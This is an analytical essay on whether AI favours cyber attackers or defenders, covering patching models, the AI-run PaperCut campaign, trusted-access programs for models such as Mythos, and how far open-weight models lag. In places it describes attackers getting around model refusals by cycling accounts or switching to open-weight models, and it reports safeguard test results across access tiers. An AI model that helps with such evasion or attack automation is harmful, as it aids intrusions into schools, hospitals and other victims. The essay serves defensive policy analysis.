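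They then consider how AI would affect an organization that receives five flaws per unit of time and can patch 2.5. Without AI, attackers exploit 2.06 of the five. If AI quadruples the speed at which flaws arrive, attackers work and defenders patch, the queue stays the same length, but attackers exploit 8.24 of the 20 flaws that now arrive per unit of time. If defenders don't use AI, attackers exploit 13.23.

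With equal progress, attackers exploit 41% of the flaws that arrive, the same share as before. The number exploited rises to 8.24 because AI is assumed to quadruple the supply of flaws, from five to 20, not because equal progress favors attackers. That assumption could be right if AI leads to far more badly written code. If AI only uncovers existing flaws sooner, the supply should eventually run down. The attack-only case is more worrying, because attackers exploit 66% of the flaws that arrive.

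Yun and colleagues also fitted their model to 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects. Fix times varied enormously, and very long delays were much more common than a standard queueing model would predict. In simulations based on these data, adjusting the amount of patching over time cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger total budget. Real maintainers can't shift their working hours that easily, but the result suggests that the timing of their work matters as well as the amount.

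In the other paper, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) assume that defenders must discover a flaw before they can queue it for patching, and that each attacker who uses a flaw attracts more attackers to it. They cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems.

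In this model, the average number of attacks on a flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and, after allowing for new arrivals, more slowly than they patch them. In the example without AI, the group of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. Cosandal and colleagues then double the abilities of both sides. Patching rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the group of attackers now grows at 0.55, faster than discovery, so the average becomes infinite.

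The average number of attacks per flaw is infinite because a few flaws go undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that they push it up without limit. In reality attackers would run out of computers to attack, so "infinite" is better read as "very large".

The doubling in the example is also not entirely equal, because AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which they finish their attack and leave. As a result, their growth rate more than triples. If AI doubled both rates, the same formula would give about seven attacks per flaw, down from 34. It isn't clear which version is more realistic, but a small change in what AI speeds up changes the result from much worse for defenders to better. The example is therefore weak evidence that equal progress hurts defenders.

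The advice to strengthen the slowest step is better supported. Cosandal and colleagues prove that defenders with a fixed budget for discovery and patching should split it so that neither step lags behind the other. In open-source software, where confirmed flaws are already waiting to be reported and repaired, another AI scanner is probably a poor use of additional money. But a company that has never searched its own code may need the scanner first.

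### What slowing and fixing each change

In the table of usable flaws, more capable AI moves both attackers and defenders down the rows, while better fixing moves defenders to the right. Slowing AI development delays the move down. If both sides are still near the top, a year's delay keeps the number of usable flaws at 10 for that year instead of letting it rise to 55. If they have already reached the second row, the delay keeps the number at 55 instead of letting it fall to 20.

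Nobody can observe *a* and *d*, so it is unclear which row is right. People keep finding new flaws in software that experts have checked for years, which suggests that defenders are far from finding them all. That is some reason to expect the number of usable flaws to keep rising for now. In that case a delay would help, but only if it also holds back attackers. If defenders stop at finding 50% of flaws while attackers go from finding 10% to 20%, the number of usable flaws doubles from 55 to 110, even if defenders fix 90% of the flaws they know about.

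Better fixing reduces how many flaws remain at the end, but a delay by itself doesn't. Raising *f* from 10% to 90% makes no noticeable difference in the first row, but it cuts the number remaining from 95 to 55 in the second and from 900 to 100 in the last. The benefit comes mostly later, but the work of training maintainers and replacing equipment that can't be updated has to start years earlier. A slowdown could provide some of that time.

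Extra time helps defenders only if they are patching flaws faster than new ones are reported. By November, Anthropic was reporting about 550 more open-source flaws a month than maintainers were known to be patching. Existing models would keep finding flaws during a pause in training, so at those rates the backlog would grow by about 3,300 flaws in six months.

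## Who adopts AI faster, attackers or defenders?

Even if AI improves attack and defense equally, one side may start using it sooner. In the queueing example from Yun and colleagues, attackers exploited a much larger share of flaws when only they used AI. A hospital that needs a year to adopt a new tool spends that year facing attackers who already have it.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, then asked how AI might change each one. Lohn identified 44 effects in five groups. The table gives examples from four of the groups and omits the fifth, which concerns crises between states and has little bearing on who adopts AI first.

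| Group | Could help attackers | Could help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ecosystem | More code to attack, including AI components that are easy to manipulate | Complex systems become easier to understand |
| Hardening | Exploits for flaws that are hard to patch | Rewriting insecure code, applying standard protections, testing updates |
| Digital engagements | More attacks, and faster ones | More alerts investigated, with more computing power than an intruder can use unnoticed |
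| Incentives and opportunities | Less skill needed, fewer human traces | Better analysis of scattered evidence about who attacked |

Lohn finds the field too varied to say whether AI will favor attack or defense overall. But the examples suggest that attackers can start first, because they can mostly begin alone, while nearly everything in the right-hand column requires someone to change or monitor a system that other people depend on.

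### Why attackers can start sooner

A criminal can use an AI agent that is still far too unreliable for a system administrator. Suppose an agent does its job correctly nine times out of ten. A criminal who uses it to attack 100 vulnerable companies gets into 90 of them and loses little on the other ten. An administrator who lets it update 100 servers ends up with ten broken ones. As an example of the damage a faulty update can do, Lohn cites the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines.

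Attackers can also check their results more easily than defenders. If an exploit works, the target machine does what the attacker wants. A defender who installs a fix has to check whether it broke anything else, and never gets proof that no other flaw remains. Defenders also have less information about which model to choose. GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors attacks across the internet, points out that most public cyber benchmarks test attack skills, while few test whether a model can investigate an intrusion or write rules to detect one.

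Defenders may also have to wait for approval. A company may need a purchasing process to get an AI tool, and a manager's permission before the tool can shut down a program or wipe an infected computer. Lohn notes that companies can avoid some of this, for example by approving future versions of a product in advance. Attackers have some constraints too. State hackers have superiors, and a failed attack can reveal tools and servers that took time to set up. But a criminal group can usually decide to try a new model in an afternoon.

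### What defenders have that attackers don't

Defenders control the systems under attack. They can disconnect a machine, refuse to install risky software, or require a person to approve any attempt to encrypt thousands of files, which removes much of an AI attacker's speed advantage. They also have their own source code and network records. A company can run a large model over a gigabyte of its software, while an intruder who tried to copy that gigabyte out for analysis might set off an alarm. Lohn therefore expects defenders to have the more capable AI in many fights inside their own networks.

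Defenders can also use the best models legally. Attackers have to get around refusals and bans, though some have become good at it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who register premium AI accounts automatically and cycle through free trials to subsidize their work. Others can use an open-weight model, if they are willing to wait some months for a good enough one.

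Layered protection also helps defenders, because an intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a monitoring team in turn. If the chance of passing each of four layers is 50%, about 6% of attacks get through. But an attacker's improvements at each layer also compound. If AI raises the chance of passing each layer to 80%, about 41% of attacks get through. A company that doesn't update its defenses can therefore lose much of their protection even if no single layer fails badly.

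### A contest with the same AI on both sides

One experiment removed the difference in adoption by giving attackers and defenders the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 15-minute matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had to protect a computer while attacking the other team's identical one.

The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 attempts, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. But some of the fixes damaged the services they were meant to protect. Defenders fixed a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9% of attempts, and in 15.2% they also kept every intruder out. Neither of these last two rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

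The difference wasn't significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two sides were equal. With 46 attempts each, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points in favor of attackers to 14 in favor of defenders, compared with the measured rates of 28.3% for attackers and 23.9% for defenders. The tasks also weren't equally hard, because defenders logged in with full control of their machine while attackers started with only an address. The model is also more than a year old. The defenders' apparent success rate fell by more than half, from 54.3% to 23.9%, once a fix had to leave the service working. That drop is more useful than the comparison with attackers because it measures how much the need to keep systems running limits defense.

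In the contest, every defender had an agent that started work at the same moment as the attacker's, but few real organizations are in that position.

### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that people debating attack and defense usually tacitly assume every defender resembles Google, which has expert staff, money, and a habit of trying new protections early. Trailing-edge organizations have old software, too few security staff, and trouble installing fixes on time. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (which requires something besides a password at login), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

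Neglecting security used to be a fairly reasonable gamble for small organizations, because skilled attackers were scarce and expensive and left most of them alone. As a hypothetical example, an attack that costs $2,000 in skilled labor and works one time in ten makes sense only against a victim worth at least $20,000 to the attacker. If AI reduces the cost to $20, the threshold falls to $200, so a small organization can become worth attacking even if it is no easier to break into.

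An average can be misleading because it can improve while some companies become less safe. Suppose attackers constantly target 50 well-defended companies and mostly ignore 50 poorly defended ones. AI helps the first group reduce its yearly chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%, while cheaper attacks raise the second group's chance from 5% to 15%. The average falls from 12.5% to 10%, so defense appears to be winning even though the risk to the poorly defended companies has tripled.

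Some large companies belong in this group too. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither in time.

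An AI tool that listed every machine and its software would probably have found the forgotten application. Murphy and Stone accept this and expect AI to help defenders a great deal in the long run, but they worry about who gets the help first. Better AI for writing code reaches a small company almost automatically, through improved products from its suppliers. Tools for inventory and network monitoring have to fit each organization's mixture of systems, which takes money and months of work by staff a small company doesn't have. If many organizations try to hire security experts after a wave of attacks, there won't be enough experts.

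Their paper offers little evidence on how quickly attackers would turn to these smaller targets. It came out in August 2025, when there were few AI-run attacks to study, though there are more now.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI while it runs and changes its behavior partway through. The same month, Anthropic reported that alleged Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. They targeted about 30 organizations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025).

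Google's May 2026 report describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes attackers built with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that discovering it early may have stopped them. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, so it was useful only to someone who already had a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's style, including far too many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, although Google has "high confidence" that a model helped with both. The report also describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. But according to the report, attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, to look things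 up and fix problems.

By the autumn, attackers were giving AI entire tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud account and built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents took thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours and solved technical problems without human help. SecurityBrief Asia described the wider trend more cautiously, saying attackers were "testing" such systems. In November, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a tool that Google says ran an attack from start to finish.

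Other reports suggest that AI attacks are no longer isolated experiments. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes hackers using ready-made AI attack platforms, including CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft has since linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

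It is hard to know what share of attacks these cases represent. Investigators recognize AI when an attacker is careless, as with the comments in the zero-day script, so they probably miss many cases. On the other hand, security companies get attention for announcing a "first". Failed attacks are also less likely than successful ones to reach a government's list, so Switzerland's four out of five is weak evidence of the usual success rate.

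Attackers' AI agents are at least noisy. Google found that the automated tools give up stealth for speed, and *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. This lack of stealth fits GPT-6 Astra's mediocre score for evasion in Irregular's tests. It should help any organization that monitors its network, but trailing-edge organizations often have nobody to do that.

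### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented AI-run attack is the campaign against PaperCut, the print-management program that Cosandal and colleagues used as an example. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since July and reconstructed the operation almost minute by minute.

PaperCut published a warning about the flaws in its program on 27 August 2026. Four days later, at 14:44 UTC, a probably Russian-speaking attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the warning along with the old and new versions of the program. Within 70 minutes, the attacker's AI was comparing the two versions and developing exploits. At 16:04 it prompted the attacker for permission to continue, and by 16:09 it had built a new tool. The AI broke into the first real victim, in Australia, at 18:39 and had full control of the victim's network by 21:00.

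The attacker launched hundreds of agents the next morning. They got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for cheap open-weight models. None of this needed a leading American model, and safeguards on those models can't stop attackers who use other ones.

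The campaign was less successful after the first break-in. The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and reached deeper system secrets on 147. They took full control of the network at only 12 organizations, about 3%. Layered defenses may explain the low number, and in at least one case a Cloudflare firewall did stop the attack. But GreyNoise also found that the attacker waited days before following up on some victims. Full takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, so the attacker might have achieved many more with more effort.

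The agents also sometimes failed to follow instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia, but 20 of the 440 systems were in eight of those countries. The attacker could tolerate that error rate, but no hospital would accept an AI administrator that worked on the wrong machines about 5% of the time.

Mass attacks on recently fixed flaws are older than AI hacking, as WannaCry shows, but they now take less skilled work. WannaCry's makers relied on the NSA's exploit, while the PaperCut attacker got one from a model in an afternoon. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, from a second security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, describes the same kind of work. The files Blackpoint recovered show AI tracking completed work, obstacles and next steps throughout an attack on PaperCut, though it is unclear whether the same person was behind both attacks.

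Nearly half of the compromised systems, 204 of 440, belonged to schools, universities and other education bodies. GreyNoise thinks the main reason is that so many schools use PaperCut, not that their security is unusually bad. Such institutions get hurt when attacking everyone takes about as much effort as attacking one target. In the fastest case GreyNoise describes in detail, a US high school that an elite hacker would be unlikely to target lost control of its network in seven minutes.

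### Do attackers need more exploits?

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, an essay written after the announcement of Claude Mythos, Joshua Saxe doubts that better flaw-finding will lead to a surge in attacks. Saxe argues that attackers want things such as money or secrets and get them in the easiest way available. For most attackers, that means fake emails, stolen passwords and flaws that are already public, so they don't need zero-days.

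Saxe points to failed predictions that cheap chatbots would produce a flood of convincing scams, and that cloned voices and fake videos would cause a similar surge in phone fraud and misinformation. The tools became almost free and very easy to use, but attackers adopted them only gradually. Exploits are much harder to use than chatbots, so Saxe expects attackers to adopt them even more slowly.

A reader replied under the essay that the flood of fraud did come. US losses in the FBI's internet crime reports rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year on average. But the rise started two years before ChatGPT existed, and losses can grow for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figures don't settle the argument. The reader's other point is harder to answer, because although attackers have habits and internal friction too, they probably have less of both than defenders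 do.

Saxe's account of motives fits this year's cases well. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cyber agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse ordinary business procedures to trigger payments. The PaperCut attacker used flaws that were already public and took days to follow up on some of the break-ins, which suggests that exploits weren't the scarce resource. Verizon's finding that many of the flaws under constant attack are years old supports the same conclusion.

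The prediction about volume looks weaker. Saxe lists "flaws that are already public" among the things attackers were already using, and PaperCut shows that AI can greatly reduce the work of exploiting them. Attacks can therefore multiply even if attackers want nothing new.

### Two attacked flaws out of 442

The figure skeptics like best comes from VulnCheck, which knows of attacks on only two (0.45%) of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the talk of danger was exaggerated.

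Attackers ignore nearly all published flaws, so the percentage isn't unusually low. The 141 exploited flaws Google listed for January to August 2026 are about 0.2% of the roughly 60,000 published in those months. The two companies keep different lists, so we can't conclude that Anthropic's findings attract attacks at twice the rate. With only two cases, the true rate for Anthropic's flaws could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%.

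A bigger problem with using the count of attacked flaws to measure danger is that the program is meant to prevent those attacks. Anthropic reported these flaws so that maintainers would fix them, and it keeps the details of many others secret. Attackers can use a secret flaw only if they find it themselves, and a repaired one only on machines that lack the fix. If the program worked perfectly, the count would be zero. A low count could therefore mean either that the flaws were never much use to attackers or that defenders acted in time. Telling which is true would require knowing what criminals would have done in April if they had had Mythos Preview.

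The count is more informative about Rescorla's worry that publishing a fix starts a wave of attacks. So far, publishing 442 flaws has led to known attacks on at most two of them. Some of the others are recent, and attacks can go unnoticed, but this is modest evidence that disclosing the typical AI-found flaw does little harm.

### How far behind are defenders?

The PaperCut campaign gives a rough comparison of attackers' and defenders' speed. The mass attack began five days after the warning and ended on the sixth. A business with a two-week patching policy could have met its deadline and still installed the fix eight days after the attack ended, and two-thirds of UK businesses in the survey didn't have even that policy. An organization that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have been about five weeks late. Defenders were partly lucky to get even five days, because the attacker needed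 only four hours to get from an empty workspace to a victim. If the attacker had started on 27 August, break-ins could have begun that evening.

Most flaws aren't attacked in their first week, and an organization can be slow to patch for years without being harmed. But nobody knows in advance which flaw will be attacked the way PaperCut's was, so the delay matters for any system that outsiders can reach over the internet.

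Large software makers don't seem to be behind attackers. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of Firefox flaws before the public could buy access to the model, and companies that scan their own code have fixed thousands more. Ordinary companies with a working IT department are weeks behind, mainly because updates take time to approve and install. AI could shorten that delay if companies trusted it to test updates, but the contest results suggest they shouldn't do so without checking its work.

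The slowest organizations are years behind in fixing known flaws. One way the PaperCut attacker gained full control of a network was through Windows flaws from 2021 that some victims still hadn't fixed in 2026. A better AI model won't help an organization that has nobody to run it. The systems in this campaign were self-hosted rather than on PaperCut's cloud version, so each school or small firm had to notice the warning and install the fix itself.

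## How long a head start can restricted access give defenders?

A school that takes weeks to install updates is better off if attackers have to wait longer for a new AI model. Trusted access is meant to create that wait by letting vetted defenders use a model before anyone can use the same capabilities without safeguards. This increases *T*, the head start in the crude formula *N* − *rT*. The length of *T* depends on how early defenders get access and how soon another developer releases a comparable model that nobody controls.

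### From 50 organizations to the public

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

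The Trump administration was reportedly fighting a plan to let another 70 organizations into Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 on 2 June, in more than 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare companies, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too.

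A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards pass some high-risk cyber and biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the restricted program could upgrade to Mythos 5, which stayed closed to the public. So the public waited 63 days for a Mythos-class model and still couldn't use its most dangerous cyber skills. (A US government order interrupted access to both models a few days after the release.) Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards on some models. SecurityWeek reports that the company expected the safeguards on Opus 5, released in July, to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Users could have Opus 5 search source code for flaws, but not build exploits.

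In May, OpenAI similarly offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. But OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had come out two weeks earlier. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, therefore, anyone who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards had access to much of the same capability, although GPT-5.5 did worse on the hardest tests.

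### What vetted defenders can use now

OpenAI's trusted access program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defense, such as analyzing malware and checking reported flaws, and Daybreak Red is for authorized test attacks and advanced research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members get, answered 95% of requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together, compared with 2% for the version for Blue members and 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

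Joining Blue changes almost nothing for that kind of work. According to OpenAI, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply to its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also says individuals can't apply for Red. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model.

Anthropic has had three tiers since 6 October. The details in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

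| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, exploit building | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

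Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and Glasswing's members are moving to that tier. The other two tiers mostly require paperwork. An open-source maintainer needs a paid account and a government ID to get Defense Access. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

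The Hacker News reports a test of these tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, using 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long cyber operations. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

The first two results are reassuring about misuse, because a criminal who lies his way into Defense Access still gets little help with an attack. But a small defender who wants to run a realistic attack on its own network also gets little help. The Red Team Access result means that the safeguards no longer block tasks like these, so Anthropic is relying on vetting and monitoring to stop misuse.

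### How far behind are open-weight models?

The head start is over for good once an open-weight model has the same skills, because its developer can't recall it.

In July, AISI measured the gap by giving open-weight models the same tests as older closed models and counting the months between the releases of models with similar results. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as the best closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

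AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap may also overstate defenders' advantage because it doesn't account for price. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with similar closed models.

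The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got nearly the same result with its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several cyber benchmarks into one score, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused any of 10 exploit-building tasks.

Both results measure how long it took to catch up with February's models. Mythos Preview was much harder to match. In CAISI's tests, it captured 57% of the capabilities on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

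In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It took over the small company network in The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The head start was under four months for attacking a weakly defended network and longer for building the most dangerous exploits.

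The next model was GLM-5.3, which later attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and judged it good enough at this to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were out.

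The newest measurement specific to cyber skills gives a slightly longer gap than AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. The starting date for that count matters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October and arrive at about the time of Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August leads to a time when the best closed models were much weaker.

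The gap in general ability is smaller still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. General ability isn't the same as hacking skill, but if AISI is right that attack skills improve as models get better at programming, the cyber gap will probably shrink too.

If GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, the first open-weight equivalent took less than five months, which is shorter than most forecasts made in the spring. In April, a security executive quoted Anthropic's own people as expecting such skills to be broadly available in six to 18 months. In June, the company said other developers would have them in six to 12 months.

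### What fits into 150 days

Suppose defenders get a lead of 150 days, which is within AISI's range. They spend 30 days scanning their software and triaging the findings. The software's makers then take the customary 90 days to produce a fix. The fix comes out on day 120, which leaves users 30 days to install it before attackers get an equally good model.

Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw was 43 days, so more than half of the repairs would be unfinished when the head start ended. The true share is probably higher, because that median covers the flaws organizations have the most reason to fix quickly.

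The table shows what happens when defenders shorten one step at a time.

| Change | Scan and triage | Fix | Install (median) | Total | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 43 | 163 | −13 |
| Halve scanning and triage | 15 | 90 | 43 | 148 | 2 |
| Halve installation | 30 | 90 | 22 | 142 | 8 |
| Fix within 30 days | 30 | 30 | 43 | 103 | 47 |

The 90 days allowed for fixing flaws are the easiest to shorten. Fixes often need much less time, since the serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May took two weeks on average. Anthropic is cutting its limit for serious flaws to 30 days in January. Halving installation time would save about a third as much as that cut, and would require thousands of separate organizations to change how they work.

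A shorter deadline is cheap mainly for companies with engineers to spare. Many open-source projects already have a backlog, and a shorter deadline alone won't get their patches written. For them, saving the 60 days means paying for someone's time.

The head start also depends on when defenders join. If a fix takes 90 days and installation takes 43, defenders have to confirm a flaw by day 17 for half of the repairs to be finished by day 150. If a fix takes 30 days, they have until day 77. The power, water and healthcare organizations that joined Glasswing on 2 June (day 56) were too late for the 90-day schedule and had three weeks left on the 30-day one. The three-tier program opened on day 182, too late for either schedule.

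The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. A four-month lead, the bottom of AISI's range, ends at about the time the fix comes out. A seven-month lead leaves 47 days to spare, the same margin as faster fixing gives. A delay like Z.ai's adds 14 days, just enough to cover the 13-day shortfall, so even two weeks are worth having. But these estimates are too rough to show whether the median repair would finish a day before the lead ends or a month after.

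Even a long head start doesn't fully protect users who haven't yet installed a fix, because attackers can work from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The head start delays attackers' discovery of unfixed flaws, but once a fix is published, users' safety depends on how quickly they install it.

### Would an open release in April have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start prevented much harm. He argued this autumn that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, had reached Mythos Preview's level, yet there was little public sign of harm. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine".

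"Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, followed a few weeks later, along with more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" is too mild a word for what will be an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

Neither the quiet September that Lambert cites nor the October attacks show what an attacker with an open-weight Mythos would have achieved in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's members had spent months repairing their software, and Mozilla had removed hundreds of vulnerabilities from Firefox. An attacker in April would have faced software without those repairs. Lambert's argument does count against the most extreme warnings. If they had been right, we would have expected a model as good as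 Mythos Preview to cause far more visible damage, since most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched.

### Leaks

Restricted access gives defenders a head start only while outsiders stay out. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the announcement.

Someone who borrows a vendor's login can use Mythos only until Anthropic notices and closes the account, though any exploits built in the meantime still work. Nolan's (2026) comparison to the NSA tools that ended up in WannaCry, in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, is too pessimistic for this kind of leak, because the Shadow Brokers gave everyone a permanent copy of those tools. A theft of the model's weights would be comparable to the NSA leak, and would end defenders' head start over everyone the thieves shared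 them with.

Admitting more defenders makes a leak more likely. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking access during the head start (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Careful security can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Anthropic now expects members to replace their access keys at least every seven days. It also requires phishing-resistant login methods in the higher tiers and will extend that requirement to Defense Access on 15 December.

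### Organizations outside the program

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members made up about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

The best reply is that most organizations don't need the model themselves. A hospital can't fix flaws in Windows, but it benefits if Microsoft does. So it makes sense to give the few places to makers of widely used software. But the hospital still has to install the fix, and nobody else will search for flaws in the old booking system that a local contractor built for it.

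Security companies can reach some of these organizations. OpenAI allows firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM to build its models into their products and services, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 from August. These arrangements help small companies that already pay for security services. Just Security expects many others to move to cloud services run by a few large firms with early access, which would probably make them safer but would also make them more dependent on those firms.

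The October tiers are a clear improvement for independent researchers and open-source maintainers, who can apply for Defense Access and hope for an answer in two days. Unfortunately, they still can't get the versions that build exploits freely, and a working exploit lets a maintainer verify a report quickly.

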